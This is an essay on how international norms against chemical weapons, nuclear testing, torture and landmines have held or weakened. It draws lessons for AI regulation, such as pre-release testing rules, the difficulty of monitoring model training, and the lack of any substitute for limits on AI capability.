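In 2018, the OPCW's members authorized it to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, but it would need a separate decision to do so anywhere else. Ukraine therefore carried out its own investigation with the OPCW's help (Meduza, *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports*, 2026). Its 79-page report accuses Russian troops of using tear gas in a 2024 attack. According to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026), the OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards, and 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the report. Russia's envoy said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

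Russia has faced some diplomatic consequences. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026-2028* reports that Russia failed for the third time in a row to win a seat on the body that oversees the OPCW. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs. The OPCW replied that any toxic chemical used to kill counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its origin.

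No government claims a right to use chemical weapons, so belief in the norm remains high. Compliance is worse, especially with the rule against using tear gas in war, where the stigma is weaker because many governments use the same substance on crowds at home. Implementation is also under threat. Koblentz reports that the United States has stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons, which leaves less money for measures that work even if a violator feels no shame.

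### A test ban that never entered into force

Nuclear testing began as a normal part of building weapons. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 tests since 1945, over 500 of them in the atmosphere (Kimball, 2025, *Trump's Nuclear Test Rhetoric and Reality*). Radioactive fallout turned the public against testing in the 1950s.

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. Each had made its own promise to stop, and they could not agree on how to detect underground explosions or how many inspectors to admit. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, with a series that must have taken months to prepare. The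 United States followed two weeks later, and in October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history. The pause had become more burdensome the longer it lasted because laboratories had no other good way to prove that a new design worked.

The three governments reached a narrower agreement in 1963, banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect such tests from a distance, so they did not need inspectors on each other's territory. They could also move their own tests underground, which made the treaty easy for its members to keep. Hall (2026) points out in *30 years later* that the nuclear powers did test underground and kept developing new weapons. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

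The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Negotiators in Geneva then drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but their forum worked by consensus, so India was able to block the text. Supporters took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. But the treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them could keep it from taking effect by not ratifying.

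The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs to enter into force. According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira's *Nuclear Testing*, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have done neither. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

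Even so, testing almost stopped. India and Pakistan each held a short series of tests in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Spaulding (2026), in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*, calculated that on 14 January 2026 the current period without a nuclear explosion became the longest since the first one in 1945.

### Detecting a test and defining zero

The CTBTO, the treaty's organization in Vienna, already runs the monitoring network of more than 300 stations on a provisional basis. Some stations record shocks in the ground or sound under water or very low-frequency sound in the air, while others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Shock waves show where an event happened and how large it was, and radioactive gas can prove that it was nuclear. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

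The test-ban treaty's monitoring network can identify explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Smaller ones may be impossible to distinguish from earthquakes or mining. A government can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground chamber, a technique called decoupling. The treaty provides for inspectors to investigate, but only after it enters into force. Meanwhile, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice inspection in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), an interview with the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd.

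The size limit matters because the treaty bans even the smallest nuclear explosion. The main nuclear powers interpret the treaty as a "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any experiment that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Suppose 100 splitting atoms cause 90 more to split, those cause 81, and so on. This reaction is subcritical, and it dies out after about 1,000 atoms have split. If 100 atoms instead cause 110 more to split, the reaction is supercritical and grows until the material blows apart.

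Some atoms can therefore split in a "zero yield" experiment. The limit is clear in physics but hard to check from another country, because an experiment just above it may release too little energy for distant instruments to detect.

### The laboratory substitute

In 1993 the United States began the stockpile stewardship programme to keep its nuclear weapons reliable without exploding them. Scientists use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium, stopping short of a supercritical reaction, and compare the results with computer simulations and data from old tests. The country had carried out 34 of these subcritical experiments by August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The government asked for $4.2 billion for the wider research budget in 2026. Each year the heads of the weapons laboratories report on whether the weapons are still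 safe and reliable.

The programme has changed who calls for new tests. Spaulding observes that these calls come from political advisers and think tanks, not from the scientists responsible for the weapons. Giacomo (2025) reports in *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* that the official in charge of the stockpile told Congress in 2025, "I would not advise testing".

The United States also benefits from other countries' restraint. By its own count it carried out 1,054 tests, far more than China, so a return to testing would help China catch up. In *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, Rusten (2026) thinks that China has the most to gain from new tests but is very unlikely to go first. If so, deterrence and stigma evidently help to sustain this norm too, as China may fear how the United States and Russia would respond, or fear joining North Korea as an outcast.

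American law does little to prevent nuclear testing. Congress banned underground tests after September 1996, but the ban was to lapse if any foreign state tested after that date, and several have. Each president since has continued the moratorium as a matter of policy. The government also maintains the ability to test within two to three years of an order.

### The strain since 2023

In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, saying that it wanted parity with the United States, which had never ratified. Russia remains a signatory and promised not to test unless the United States did.

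At the end of October 2025, President Donald Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Trump did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions or tests of delivery systems. Within days his energy secretary said the plans did not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin told his officials to prepare options for a Russian test.

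In the same week, the United States voted for the first time against the United Nations' annual resolution in support of the treaty. The resolution passed by 168 votes to 1, according to Rusten, with India, Mauritius and Syria abstaining. Russia and China voted in favour. The vote showed how isolated the American position was, but even a majority that large can do little to stop a country that is able to test from doing so.

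On 6 February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. A colleague later said that a magnitude 2.75 event recorded in Kazakhstan looked like a single explosion at China's Lop Nur test site. China called the allegations "outright lies".

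Floyd replied that the CTBTO's network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, both far too small for it to determine a cause with confidence. Inspectors might have settled the matter at the time, but the treaty that would send them is not in force, partly because neither the accuser nor the accused has ratified it. Six years later, much of the physical evidence may be gone.

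No country has openly tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea did on 3 September 2017. The Council on Foreign Relations noted in September 2026 that the United States had not tested in the eleven months after Trump's announcement. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (October 2026) described the American accusations against China and Russia as not independently confirmed. A very small secret test remains possible, and the American government has believed since 2019 that Russia has carried out some.

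The accusations help the norm somewhat, because the accusers treat testing as a violation and the accused deny having tested. But Trump used other countries' alleged tests, which are unproved, as a reason for the United States to test as well. Such claims are hard to disprove because of the detection gap below 500 tonnes.

### Which of these supports AI rules have

| Support | Chemical weapons | Nuclear testing | AI rules |
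|---|---|---|---|
| Stigma | Strong for lethal gas, weaker for tear gas | Fairly strong | Mostly borrowed from older norms |
| Monitoring | Inspections of declared sites and commercial plants | Worldwide sensors, but no inspections yet | Mainly what companies disclose or let outsiders examine |
| Substitute | Other weapons | Simulations and subcritical experiments | Available for some duties, but not for limits on capability |
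| Fear that rivals will respond in kind | Strong between equals | Strong | Weak if being first pays well |

An AI company that releases an untested model may attract criticism, but not the revulsion that follows a gas attack. Where uses of AI carry a stigma, it usually comes from an older norm. For example, a company whose model helped someone make nerve gas would share the stigma attached to chemical weapons. Campaigners could build on such links, as they did with landmines, but the links cover only a few uses of AI. The stigma against gas also took decades to develop, and some politicians still defended gas after seeing it used on an enormous scale.

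Monitoring is a more serious weakness. A nuclear explosion sends a signal through rock that other countries can record without anyone's permission, whereas a company can train and test a model without producing a comparable signal. Chemical inspections are a better precedent because they already cover private companies whose products have both peaceful and dangerous uses. But chemical inspectors can analyse a sample, while AI inspectors would have to judge how a system might behave in untested situations. Like the inspectors in Syria, they also wouldn't know what the owner had failed to disclose.

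Substitutes are more promising for some rules. A duty to test a model before release delays a product without forbidding it, and better testing tools would shorten the delay. A rule that a person must be able to stop an AI agent would be easier to keep if oversight did not slow the agent much. The United States deliberately funded its substitute for nuclear testing, and governments or companies could do the same for AI oversight.

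A limit on how capable a model may be has no such substitute, because companies are trying to sell greater capability. The nuclear example also depends on weapons designers mostly maintaining old designs. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts worry that new warheads will bring demands for new tests. AI companies face this problem with every new model, which may behave in ways that tests of the last one did not reveal.

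## How a settled norm weakens: torture after 11 September 2001

Governments that used poison gas usually denied it. After 11 September 2001 the United States tortured prisoners in secret and kept telling the world that it opposed torture, but it also wrote legal opinions to justify what it was doing.

The norm against torture was, on paper, one of the best established. The Convention against Torture, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1984, forbids public officials to deliberately cause severe pain or suffering to get information, punish or intimidate. It allows no exceptions, even in war or an emergency. The United States helped to draft the treaty, ratified it in 1994 and made torture a federal crime. In a 1999 report quoted by Schmidt and Sikkink, it told the committee that monitors the treaty that "no exceptional circumstances may be invoked as a justification of torture",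 but within three years its lawyers were arguing otherwise.

### Ways to challenge a norm

A government can say openly that a norm is wrong, as Germany did when it argued that gas was no crueller than artillery. It can accept the norm but deny that it applies to a particular war or kind of person. It can also keep the norm's wording but change the meaning of a key term, or break the norm in secret while affirming it in public. President George W. Bush's administration combined several of these methods. The AI examples below are invented and concern a rule that companies must test models before release.

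| Challenge | Torture after 2001 | AI testing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disputing validity | The president may authorize torture whatever the law says | Companies should be free to release untested models |
| Disputing application | The Geneva Conventions do not cover this war | The rule does not cover models that only staff use |
| Redefining terms | Only the most extreme pain counts as torture | A brief automated check counts as a test |
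| Violating in secret | The CIA tortures prisoners while officials deny it | The company announces tests that it skipped |

Schmidt and Sikkink describe the American policy as "covert validity contestation", a hidden attack on the norm against torture itself. The political scientist Andrea Birdsall had argued that the United States disputed only what the norm meant and how it worked in practice. Schmidt and Sikkink reply that allowing no exceptions is part of the norm's core, so an official who argues for an exception is attacking the norm, whatever the official calls it.

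Their reply fits the claim about presidential power best. The claim about the Geneva Conventions looks more like an ordinary dispute over application, since governments often argue about which wars a treaty covers. The difference matters because Zimmermann and colleagues found that a norm tends to weaken when challengers attack its core claims. Secrecy complicates that finding, because a government that hides its argument can't persuade others but also avoids the criticism that an open challenge would attract.

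### The programme and its exposure

Lawyers in the Justice and Defense Departments set out the new position in 2002 and 2003, in what critics later called the torture memos. They argued that the Geneva Conventions, which give prisoners absolute protection from torture, did not apply to the conflict in Afghanistan. Some officials took this to mean that torture was allowed there, although the Convention against Torture applies in both war and peace.

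The lawyers also narrowed the definition of torture. Under a memo of 1 August 2002, signed by Jay Bybee of the Justice Department, physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. The legal scholar Harold Koh objected that this definition would have cleared Saddam Hussein. Finally, the lawyers claimed the president could override national and international law to authorize torture.

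From late 2001 to early 2009 the CIA ran a secret programme of "rendition, detention and interrogation". Rendition meant seizing suspects and moving them between countries without normal legal process. Schmidt and Sikkink give estimates that the programme held at least 119 prisoners and that forty foreign governments, plus Hong Kong, actively helped. Interrogators subjected some prisoners to waterboarding, which makes a person feel that they are drowning.

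In 2004 newspapers and broadcasters published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and the memos leaked. Administration officials had also attacked the lawyers' reasoning. The Justice Department withdrew the memos that year and replaced them with ones closer to international law, but torture and cruel treatment continued in secret prisons until late 2007. Someone who tracked only the legal documents would therefore have dated the norm's recovery three years too early.

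Officials continued to deny torture in public. "We do not torture," Bush said in 2005, a statement that *9/11's Legacy of Torture* (Orpett, 2026) sets beside his later admissions. In 2006 he acknowledged that the CIA had used "an alternative set of procedures", but said the Justice Department had found them lawful. The government sent experts abroad to defend its treatment of prisoners. In 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody, but the same law gave officials what Schmidt and Sikkink call retroactive immunity.

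### The American position since 2009

President Barack Obama banned such treatment again in January 2009 and withdrew the remaining legal opinions. In 2015 Congress limited interrogators to the methods in an army manual, which made the ban harder for a later president to lift. Obama said in 2014 that "we tortured some folks", but his government prosecuted nobody for the programme.

Donald Trump promised during the 2016 campaign to bring back methods worse than waterboarding, and his first administration drafted an order to restore some of Bush's policies. It did not carry out the plan. Schmidt and Sikkink attribute this largely to resistance from the armed forces and foreign policy officials, including the defence secretary, James Mattis.

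In November 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's regular resolution condemning torture, as Rona (2025) reported in *Does the United States Still Oppose Torture?* Only Argentina and Israel joined it, while 169 countries voted in favour. Governments had adopted earlier versions without a vote, including three during Trump's first term. In explaining its vote, the United States complained about wasteful and repetitive resolutions and did not mention torture.

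The vote is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it seems. The United States was opposing many resolutions at the time, including ones on consumer product safety and disaster risk reduction, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. In a longer statement, which Human Rights Voices reprinted in *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions* (2025), the United States said that it cast these votes to protest empty gestures and did not dispute the merits of the causes.

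The silence about torture is more troubling. On the same day, the American delegate gave nearly the same speech before voting against a resolution on racism, but added that the United States condemned racial hatred and supported an end to discrimination (United Nations, *Tercera Comisión, 51ª sesión plenaria*, 2025, automatic transcript). The torture speech contained no equivalent statement. In its *EU Explanation of Vote* (2025), the European Union called the prohibition absolute and regretted that the Assembly could not "speak with one unequivocal voice".

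American law still forbids torture. Rona points out that Congress strengthened the War Crimes Act with support from both parties in December 2022, and that the Justice Department has prosecuted people for torture committed abroad. The courts still penalize it too. In August 2026 a judge threw out statements that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, accused of planning the 2001 attacks, had made to the FBI (Center for Victims of Torture, *CVT Responds as Key Evidence Derived from Torture is Excluded*). Mohammed was still awaiting trial twenty-five years after the attacks (Deese and Brest 2026, *CIA torture casts shadow over 9/11 prosecution 25 years later*).

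### How other governments reacted

Schmidt and Sikkink looked for damage to the norm abroad, using the four measures of robustness described earlier. Support for the treaties held up. No state withdrew from the Convention against Torture or the two regional treaties, and more than forty countries joined the convention between 2000 and 2017. But ten of the new members refused to recognize the monitoring committee's authority, compared with five of the 120 or so earlier members. Other governments became stricter about conditions that states attached to joining. After 2000, 26 countries formally objected to reservations that they thought undermined the treaty, and Qatar withdrew its own.

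Schmidt and Sikkink looked for evidence of private reactions in 251,287 American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks obtained and published. More than two-thirds dated from 2004 to 2008, when the dispute was at its height. Diplomats tend to speak more frankly in private meetings than in United Nations debates, but the collection contains nothing classified top secret and covers some countries much better than others.

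The cables show that close allies objected, though often timidly. Between August 2002 and August 2003, Dutch officials brought up the American prison at Guantánamo Bay every time the two countries discussed human rights, with little effect. By 2004 many European officials were so frustrated that they avoided the subject in formal meetings. The European Union made no public statement on the secret prisons until December 2006, three months after Bush admitted they existed, and it buried that statement in a longer document.

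Besides complaining, some allies delayed or restricted their cooperation with the United States. Dutch politicians feared that prisoners taken by Dutch soldiers might end up in Guantánamo, which delayed a deployment to Afghanistan by nearly two and a half years. Finland put off ratifying an extradition treaty, and Britain began to require advance requests for American intelligence flights through its airports.

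Governments that tortured their own prisoners found the American example useful. Sudan borrowed the category of "illegal combatants" to justify some of its actions. After the Gambian government arrested suspected coup plotters and tortured some of them, the Speaker of parliament compared the government's policies with those at Guantánamo. China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba used the example to deflect criticism, saying in a 2007 debate at the United Nations that the United States had no standing to lecture anyone on human rights. In accusing it of hypocrisy, they still treated the norm as valid. Schmidt and Sikkink found no government that praised torture or declared the norm dead.

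The institutions that enforce the ban also grew. The number of states with a standing invitation to United Nations human rights investigators rose from 2 in 1999 to 32 in 2001 and 117 in 2017. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence, along with two Italians, for kidnapping a man in Milan and sending him to Egypt, where interrogators tortured him. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Lithuania and Italy over their part in the CIA programme. It ordered Poland to pay two prisoners a total of $250,000.

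Schmidt and Sikkink conclude that officials resisted American policy most where they expected courts or voters to hold them responsible. Irish officials, for example, worried that a flight carrying prisoners through Shannon airport would put Ireland in breach of the ban. The explanation is plausible, but the prospect of a court case deters officials only if they think that somebody will find out. Poland, Romania and Lithuania let the CIA use their territory even though they were already subject to the European Court of Human Rights.

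### What the torture scores show

Schmidt and Sikkink measured torture itself using scores from the CIRI Human Rights Data Project for 202 countries from 1981 to 2011. The project's researchers read the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department and scored each country from 0 to 2 every year. In the version Schmidt and Sikkink present, 0 means no reported torture and 2 means systematic torture.

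The world average torture score rose mainly between 1981 and 1990, when the United States was supporting the norm, and was roughly flat after 2000. If governments everywhere had followed the American example, the average should have risen once the photographs and memos became public in 2004. A flat average doesn't prove the example did no harm, because torture might otherwise have declined. A country already at the maximum score of 2 could also torture more people without its score changing.

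Schmidt and Sikkink then separated from the rest the forty states that had actively helped the CIA by assisting in a kidnapping, hosting a secret prison or torturing a prisoner on its behalf. Thirteen others had only let aircraft fly over, land or refuel, so they stayed in the comparison group. In the years just before 2001, the difference between the two groups' average scores was not statistically significant. Afterwards, the active participants scored worse than the rest.

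This comparison follows the logic of a method known as difference in differences. Let *P* be the participants' average score and *N* the average for other countries. The estimated effect of taking part is

(*P*after − *P*before) − (*N*after − *N*before).

In an invented example where the participants rose from 1.2 to 1.5 and the others from 1.2 to 1.3, the estimate would be 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as human rights monitors applying stricter standards over time. The estimate equals the effect of participation only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without participation, which nobody can observe.

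Participants and other countries had similar scores before 2001, which is evidence against the possibility that the CIA chose partners that already tortured. Schmidt and Sikkink doubt that scores rose because publicity led monitors to examine the participants more closely. A Council of Europe inquiry exposed European states in 2007, but the jump in scores in 2006 and 2007 came almost entirely from elsewhere, including Algeria, Yemen, Jordan and Malaysia. They think it more likely that working with the CIA gave governments a "green light". Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia, for example, used rendition, secret detention and torture against their own enemies after collaborating with the agency.

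A common cause is harder to rule out. The CIA looked for help where it expected to find terrorists, and governments facing worse insurgencies might have tortured more people anyway. The three East African governments were dealing with a war in Somalia and rebels in Ethiopia. Schmidt and Sikkink accept that torture in Syria, another participant, grew worse for several reasons. Similar scores before 2001 don't show that the two groups faced similar threats afterwards. A participant's score may also include the prisoners it tortured for the CIA, so part of the rise may reflect the programme itself rather than its later influence.

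In a separate 2018 study, Schmidt and Sikkink found that the records of democratic participants did not worsen. If the green light was real, it seems to have mattered mainly to governments that had little to fear from courts or elections.

### Whether the norm died

In *Norm regress*, McKeown (2007) described the "slow death" of the norm against torture. In McKeown's account, Bush's officials had weakened the norm by presenting torture as a necessary tool against terrorism, and Americans had come to see torture as normal. Most of the world still accepted the norm, but further torture by liberal states might cause a crisis of legitimacy there too.

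Later events support McKeown's claims about American opinion better than those about policy. Schmidt and Sikkink report that the public moved towards accepting torture after 2001, and a candidate who promised to use it won the presidency. Yet the programme ended and the law became stricter. McKeown's warning about other liberal states is hard to test because none has since run a comparable programme and defended it in the same way.

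*How Norms Die* (Kutz, 2014) covers only norms on the use of force in national security policy, chiefly the bans on torture and assassination. Kutz thinks that professional groups such as the military maintain these norms best, because they are fairly insulated from politics and need to act consistently over time. In his view, democracies are good at adopting humane rules because their politicians respond to public feeling, but this also lets a frightened public and its leaders overrule the professionals. He adds that a dormant norm can revive, and that Obama arguably revived the ban on torture.

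Both parts of the American case fit this account. After 2001, the strongest opponents of torture were the military and the FBI, but civilian officials overruled or bypassed them. In 2017, when there was no comparable panic, the professionals prevailed over a president who favoured torture. By then a law also supported their position, so the calmer mood may not fully explain the outcome.

*How Norms Die: A Response* (2014), a reply on the website of *Ethics & International Affairs*, objects that a norm which fails at the first serious threat was never strong. It argues that great powers follow humane rules when they expect their enemies to do the same, and drop them when they are fighting for survival or facing opponents who ignore the rules. The fight against al-Qaeda seemed to meet both conditions. This helps to explain why American lawyers began with the Geneva Conventions, which grew out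 of wars between states. Reciprocity does less to explain why the norm came back, since al-Qaeda had not started treating prisoners humanely by 2004, when the Justice Department withdrew the memos, or by 2009, when Obama ended the programme.

Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, offer a more general theory based on six cases. If a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders, the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. A precise norm in changing surroundings dies because nobody can reinterpret it to suit the new conditions, while a vague norm in stable surroundings survives with a narrower scope.

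The theory is hard to test on the torture case alone, because its conditions leave so much room for judgement. The case seems to contradict the theory, since the world's most powerful state challenged a precise norm after a shock that transformed its security policy, and the norm survived. But the theory applies only if the challengers are stronger overall, and Schmidt and Sikkink doubt that the United States and its partners were. The norm is also only partly precise. It clearly allows no exceptions, but "severe" pain is open to interpretation, and the Bybee memo exploited that word. The theory's term "surroundings" is ambiguous too, as it could mean the terrorist threat, which changed, or human rights law, which did not.

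Percy and Sandholtz argue that norms are resilient because of the norms around them, and they count the ban on torture among four norms that other scholars had wrongly pronounced dead. By death they mean that a norm would "cease to exist in any form". Lantis and Wunderlich (2018), in *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters*, argue something similar by comparing nuclear disarmament, which belongs to a treaty system, with the ban on assassinating foreign adversaries, which does not. The American record fits this argument. Obama ended the torture programme, which violated several treaties, but expanded drone strikes on suspected terrorists, which many critics regard as assassination. Treaties may not be the whole reason, since officials also believed that the strikes worked, and suspects killed in them could not testify about their treatment, as detainees could.

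Percy and Sandholtz are right about the torture norm by their own definition, but that definition is very easy to satisfy. The norm would meet it even if every government tortured prisoners, as long as they all condemned torture. García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, deals with this by separating belief from behaviour. In her version of the life cycle, a norm can be fully internalized while people still dispute it and break it, and regression is a possible fourth stage. This describes the torture case better than Finnemore and Sikkink's idea of near-automatic compliance, but knowing that the norm is internalized no longer helps predict how prisoners are likely to be treated.

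### When a norm survives mainly in words

The United States never renounced the ban on torture, and this had practical effects. Its own officials could attack the memos as bad law, and Obama could present his order as a return to existing obligations. Foreign courts had rules to apply, and an American judge had grounds for excluding evidence twenty years later. All of this would have been harder if the government had openly rejected the norm.

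Officials also used the ban to support their denials, reasoning that torture was illegal and the United States obeyed the law. Torture continued for three years after the memos were withdrawn, and Amnesty International reported in 2014 that 141 countries practised it, many of them parties to the convention. The norm helped people correct the violation once they knew about it, but was much less help in discovering it.

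Some of the facts are still emerging. The CIA has acknowledged waterboarding three men. Hindustan Times reported in *CIA waterboarded more 9/11 terror suspects than it admitted* (2026) that FBI records, which the New York Times had obtained through a lawsuit, suggested in November 2026 that the CIA had waterboarded others. A translator at a secret prison near Kabul told an FBI agent in 2012 that he saw another prisoner on a board with its head tilted down into water. Democracy Now! reports in *Ex-Contractor’s Testimony Suggests CIA Tortured More Prisoners Than It Admitted* (2026) that nobody has faced criminal charges for the torture or the apparent cover-up.

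## Leaving a treaty under military threat: the landmine withdrawals

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland openly and lawfully left the 1997 landmine ban because their governments had decided that they needed landmines. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. By contrast, no government left the Convention against Torture in the years after 2001, including those that were torturing prisoners.

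### The five exits

Support for leaving the treaty grew first in Finland. A Finnish commander's remarks started a debate about bringing mines back, and in November 2024 Prime Minister Petteri Orpo told his Nordic and Baltic colleagues that the discussion was serious. Estonia's prime minister said his country was "following the Finnish lead", according to SpaceWar. In March 2025 ministers from the three Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, and Orpo made a similar statement in April. Finland's parliament approved the exit by 157 votes to 18, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*. All five governments gave formal notice that summer.

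Eight members of the treaty bordered Russia at the start of 2025:

| Member | Joined | Notice of withdrawal | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | July 1998 | None | Still a member |
| Lithuania | May 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Belarus | September 2003 | None | Still a member |
| Estonia | May 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | July 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
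| Ukraine | December 2005 | None, but claimed a "suspension" in July 2025 | Still a member |
| Finland | January 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | December 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

### The exit clause

Article 20 of the treaty lets any member leave, but the member must explain its reasons to the other members, the United Nations and the Security Council, and then wait six months. If it is fighting a war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. Many arms treaties have no such wartime restriction. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a member leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

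The bar on wartime withdrawal stops a government from dropping the ban when mines are most tempting, but it protects the ban better against sudden panic than against a danger people can see coming. It did not stop the five countries that left, because they were at peace, and it may even have hurried them. A government that fears an invasion has to give notice at least six months before the invasion begins, so waiting to see whether the threat is real could mean losing the right to leave.

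### Ukraine's "suspension"

Ukraine was already at war, so under Article 20 a withdrawal could not take effect until the fighting ended. On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said he had signed a decree proposing withdrawal. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) for that reason called this a symbolic move to gain political cover. In July Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty.

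Ukraine argued that a state fighting an international war may suspend some of its treaty obligations. Researchers for Landmine Monitor, the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, reject this. UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) records their argument that the treaty plainly covers wartime, because Article 1 forbids the use of mines "under any circumstances" and Article 19 allows no reservations. Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia sent formal objections to the United Nations. In December 2025 the annual meeting of members affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *22MSP Final Report* (2025).

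The ruling did not change what happened on the battlefield. Ukraine stayed away from the meeting. Human Rights Watch says Ukraine has used anti-personnel mines since 2022 and received more from the United States in 2024, in violation of the treaty. UN News (2025) reported signs of new Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025, including mines that drones apparently dropped. Russia, which never joined the treaty, has used mines on a far larger scale.

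The members still had good reason to be firm. If they had accepted the suspension, any member could have suspended the ban as soon as a war began, and the ban would have applied only in peacetime, when armies have much less use for mines. Ukraine presented its claim as a question about one war, but the claim challenged the core of the norm, much as the American lawyers' case for torture in an emergency had.

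### New mines and a new American policy

Finland, Lithuania and Poland all plan to make anti-personnel mines again, and Finland has moved fastest. By February 2026 its army was teaching conscripts to lay them. Rabechault (2026), in *In Finland's forests, soldiers re-learn how to lay anti-personnel mines*, watched one stretch a wire between two pine trees, with a hidden mine some 20 metres away. News came in October that Finland would build a million mines, which Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, linked to Russia's military build-up near northern Europe. Finland had finished destroying its old stockpile of a million mines in 2015. According to Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (2026), the first new models are expected in 2027.

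The United States never joined the treaty, but for years it behaved in many ways like a member. According to Abramson, it made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once (in Afghanistan in 2002), transferred none that the treaty would ban until it supplied Ukraine in 2024, and spent more than any other country on clearing them. On 2 December 2025, during the members' annual meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the restrictive policy that the Biden administration had adopted in 2022. His directive called for a new policy without geographical limits, under which commanders would decide when to use "non-persistent" mines, which are built to stop working after a time but which the treaty also bans.

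This reversal may matter more for the norm than any one of the five exits. American restraint was some of the best evidence that the stigma influenced even a great power that had a use for mines, and Hegseth's directive shows how easily that restraint could be undone. Biden had imposed it as policy, so the next administration could end it without a vote in Congress or six months' notice.

### Military value and civilian harm

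The withdrawing countries all gave the same main reason, that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made their region more dangerous. Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, added that mines are a defensive weapon and especially suited to Finnish terrain. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a November 2026 study by Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), found several causes for Finland's decision. The most important was that the war in Ukraine had changed how Finns judged Russian strategy and tactics. The others included Finland's population and economy, and political shifts in Finland and the United States.

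Supporters of the treaty responded mainly by pointing to the harm to civilians. Civilians made up at least 84 per cent of the people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, and clearing the land afterwards can take decades. 101 Nobel laureates, including the former Polish president Lech Wałęsa, urged the five governments not to leave. African members led by South Africa asked them to reconsider. At the December meeting, some delegations acknowledged the departing states' fears, while others said that no military use could justify the harm.

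The two sides were partly arguing about different uses of mines. The campaign of the 1990s stressed that mines had little offensive value, but Finland wants them to slow an attacker. The war in Ukraine has shown that large minefields can do this, most clearly in 2023, when Russian minefields held up a Ukrainian offensive. But those minefields mixed anti-personnel mines with anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, so it is hard to say how much the anti-personnel mines added. That added value is what a government gains by leaving the treaty, and neither side has published a convincing estimate of it.

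The harm is also uncertain, because mines in storage injure nobody and Finland may never lay them. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, warned of civilian casualties and a weakening of humanitarian protections. Those protections could weaken even without a war in Finland, because a prosperous democracy that makes mines again makes them look more acceptable to others.

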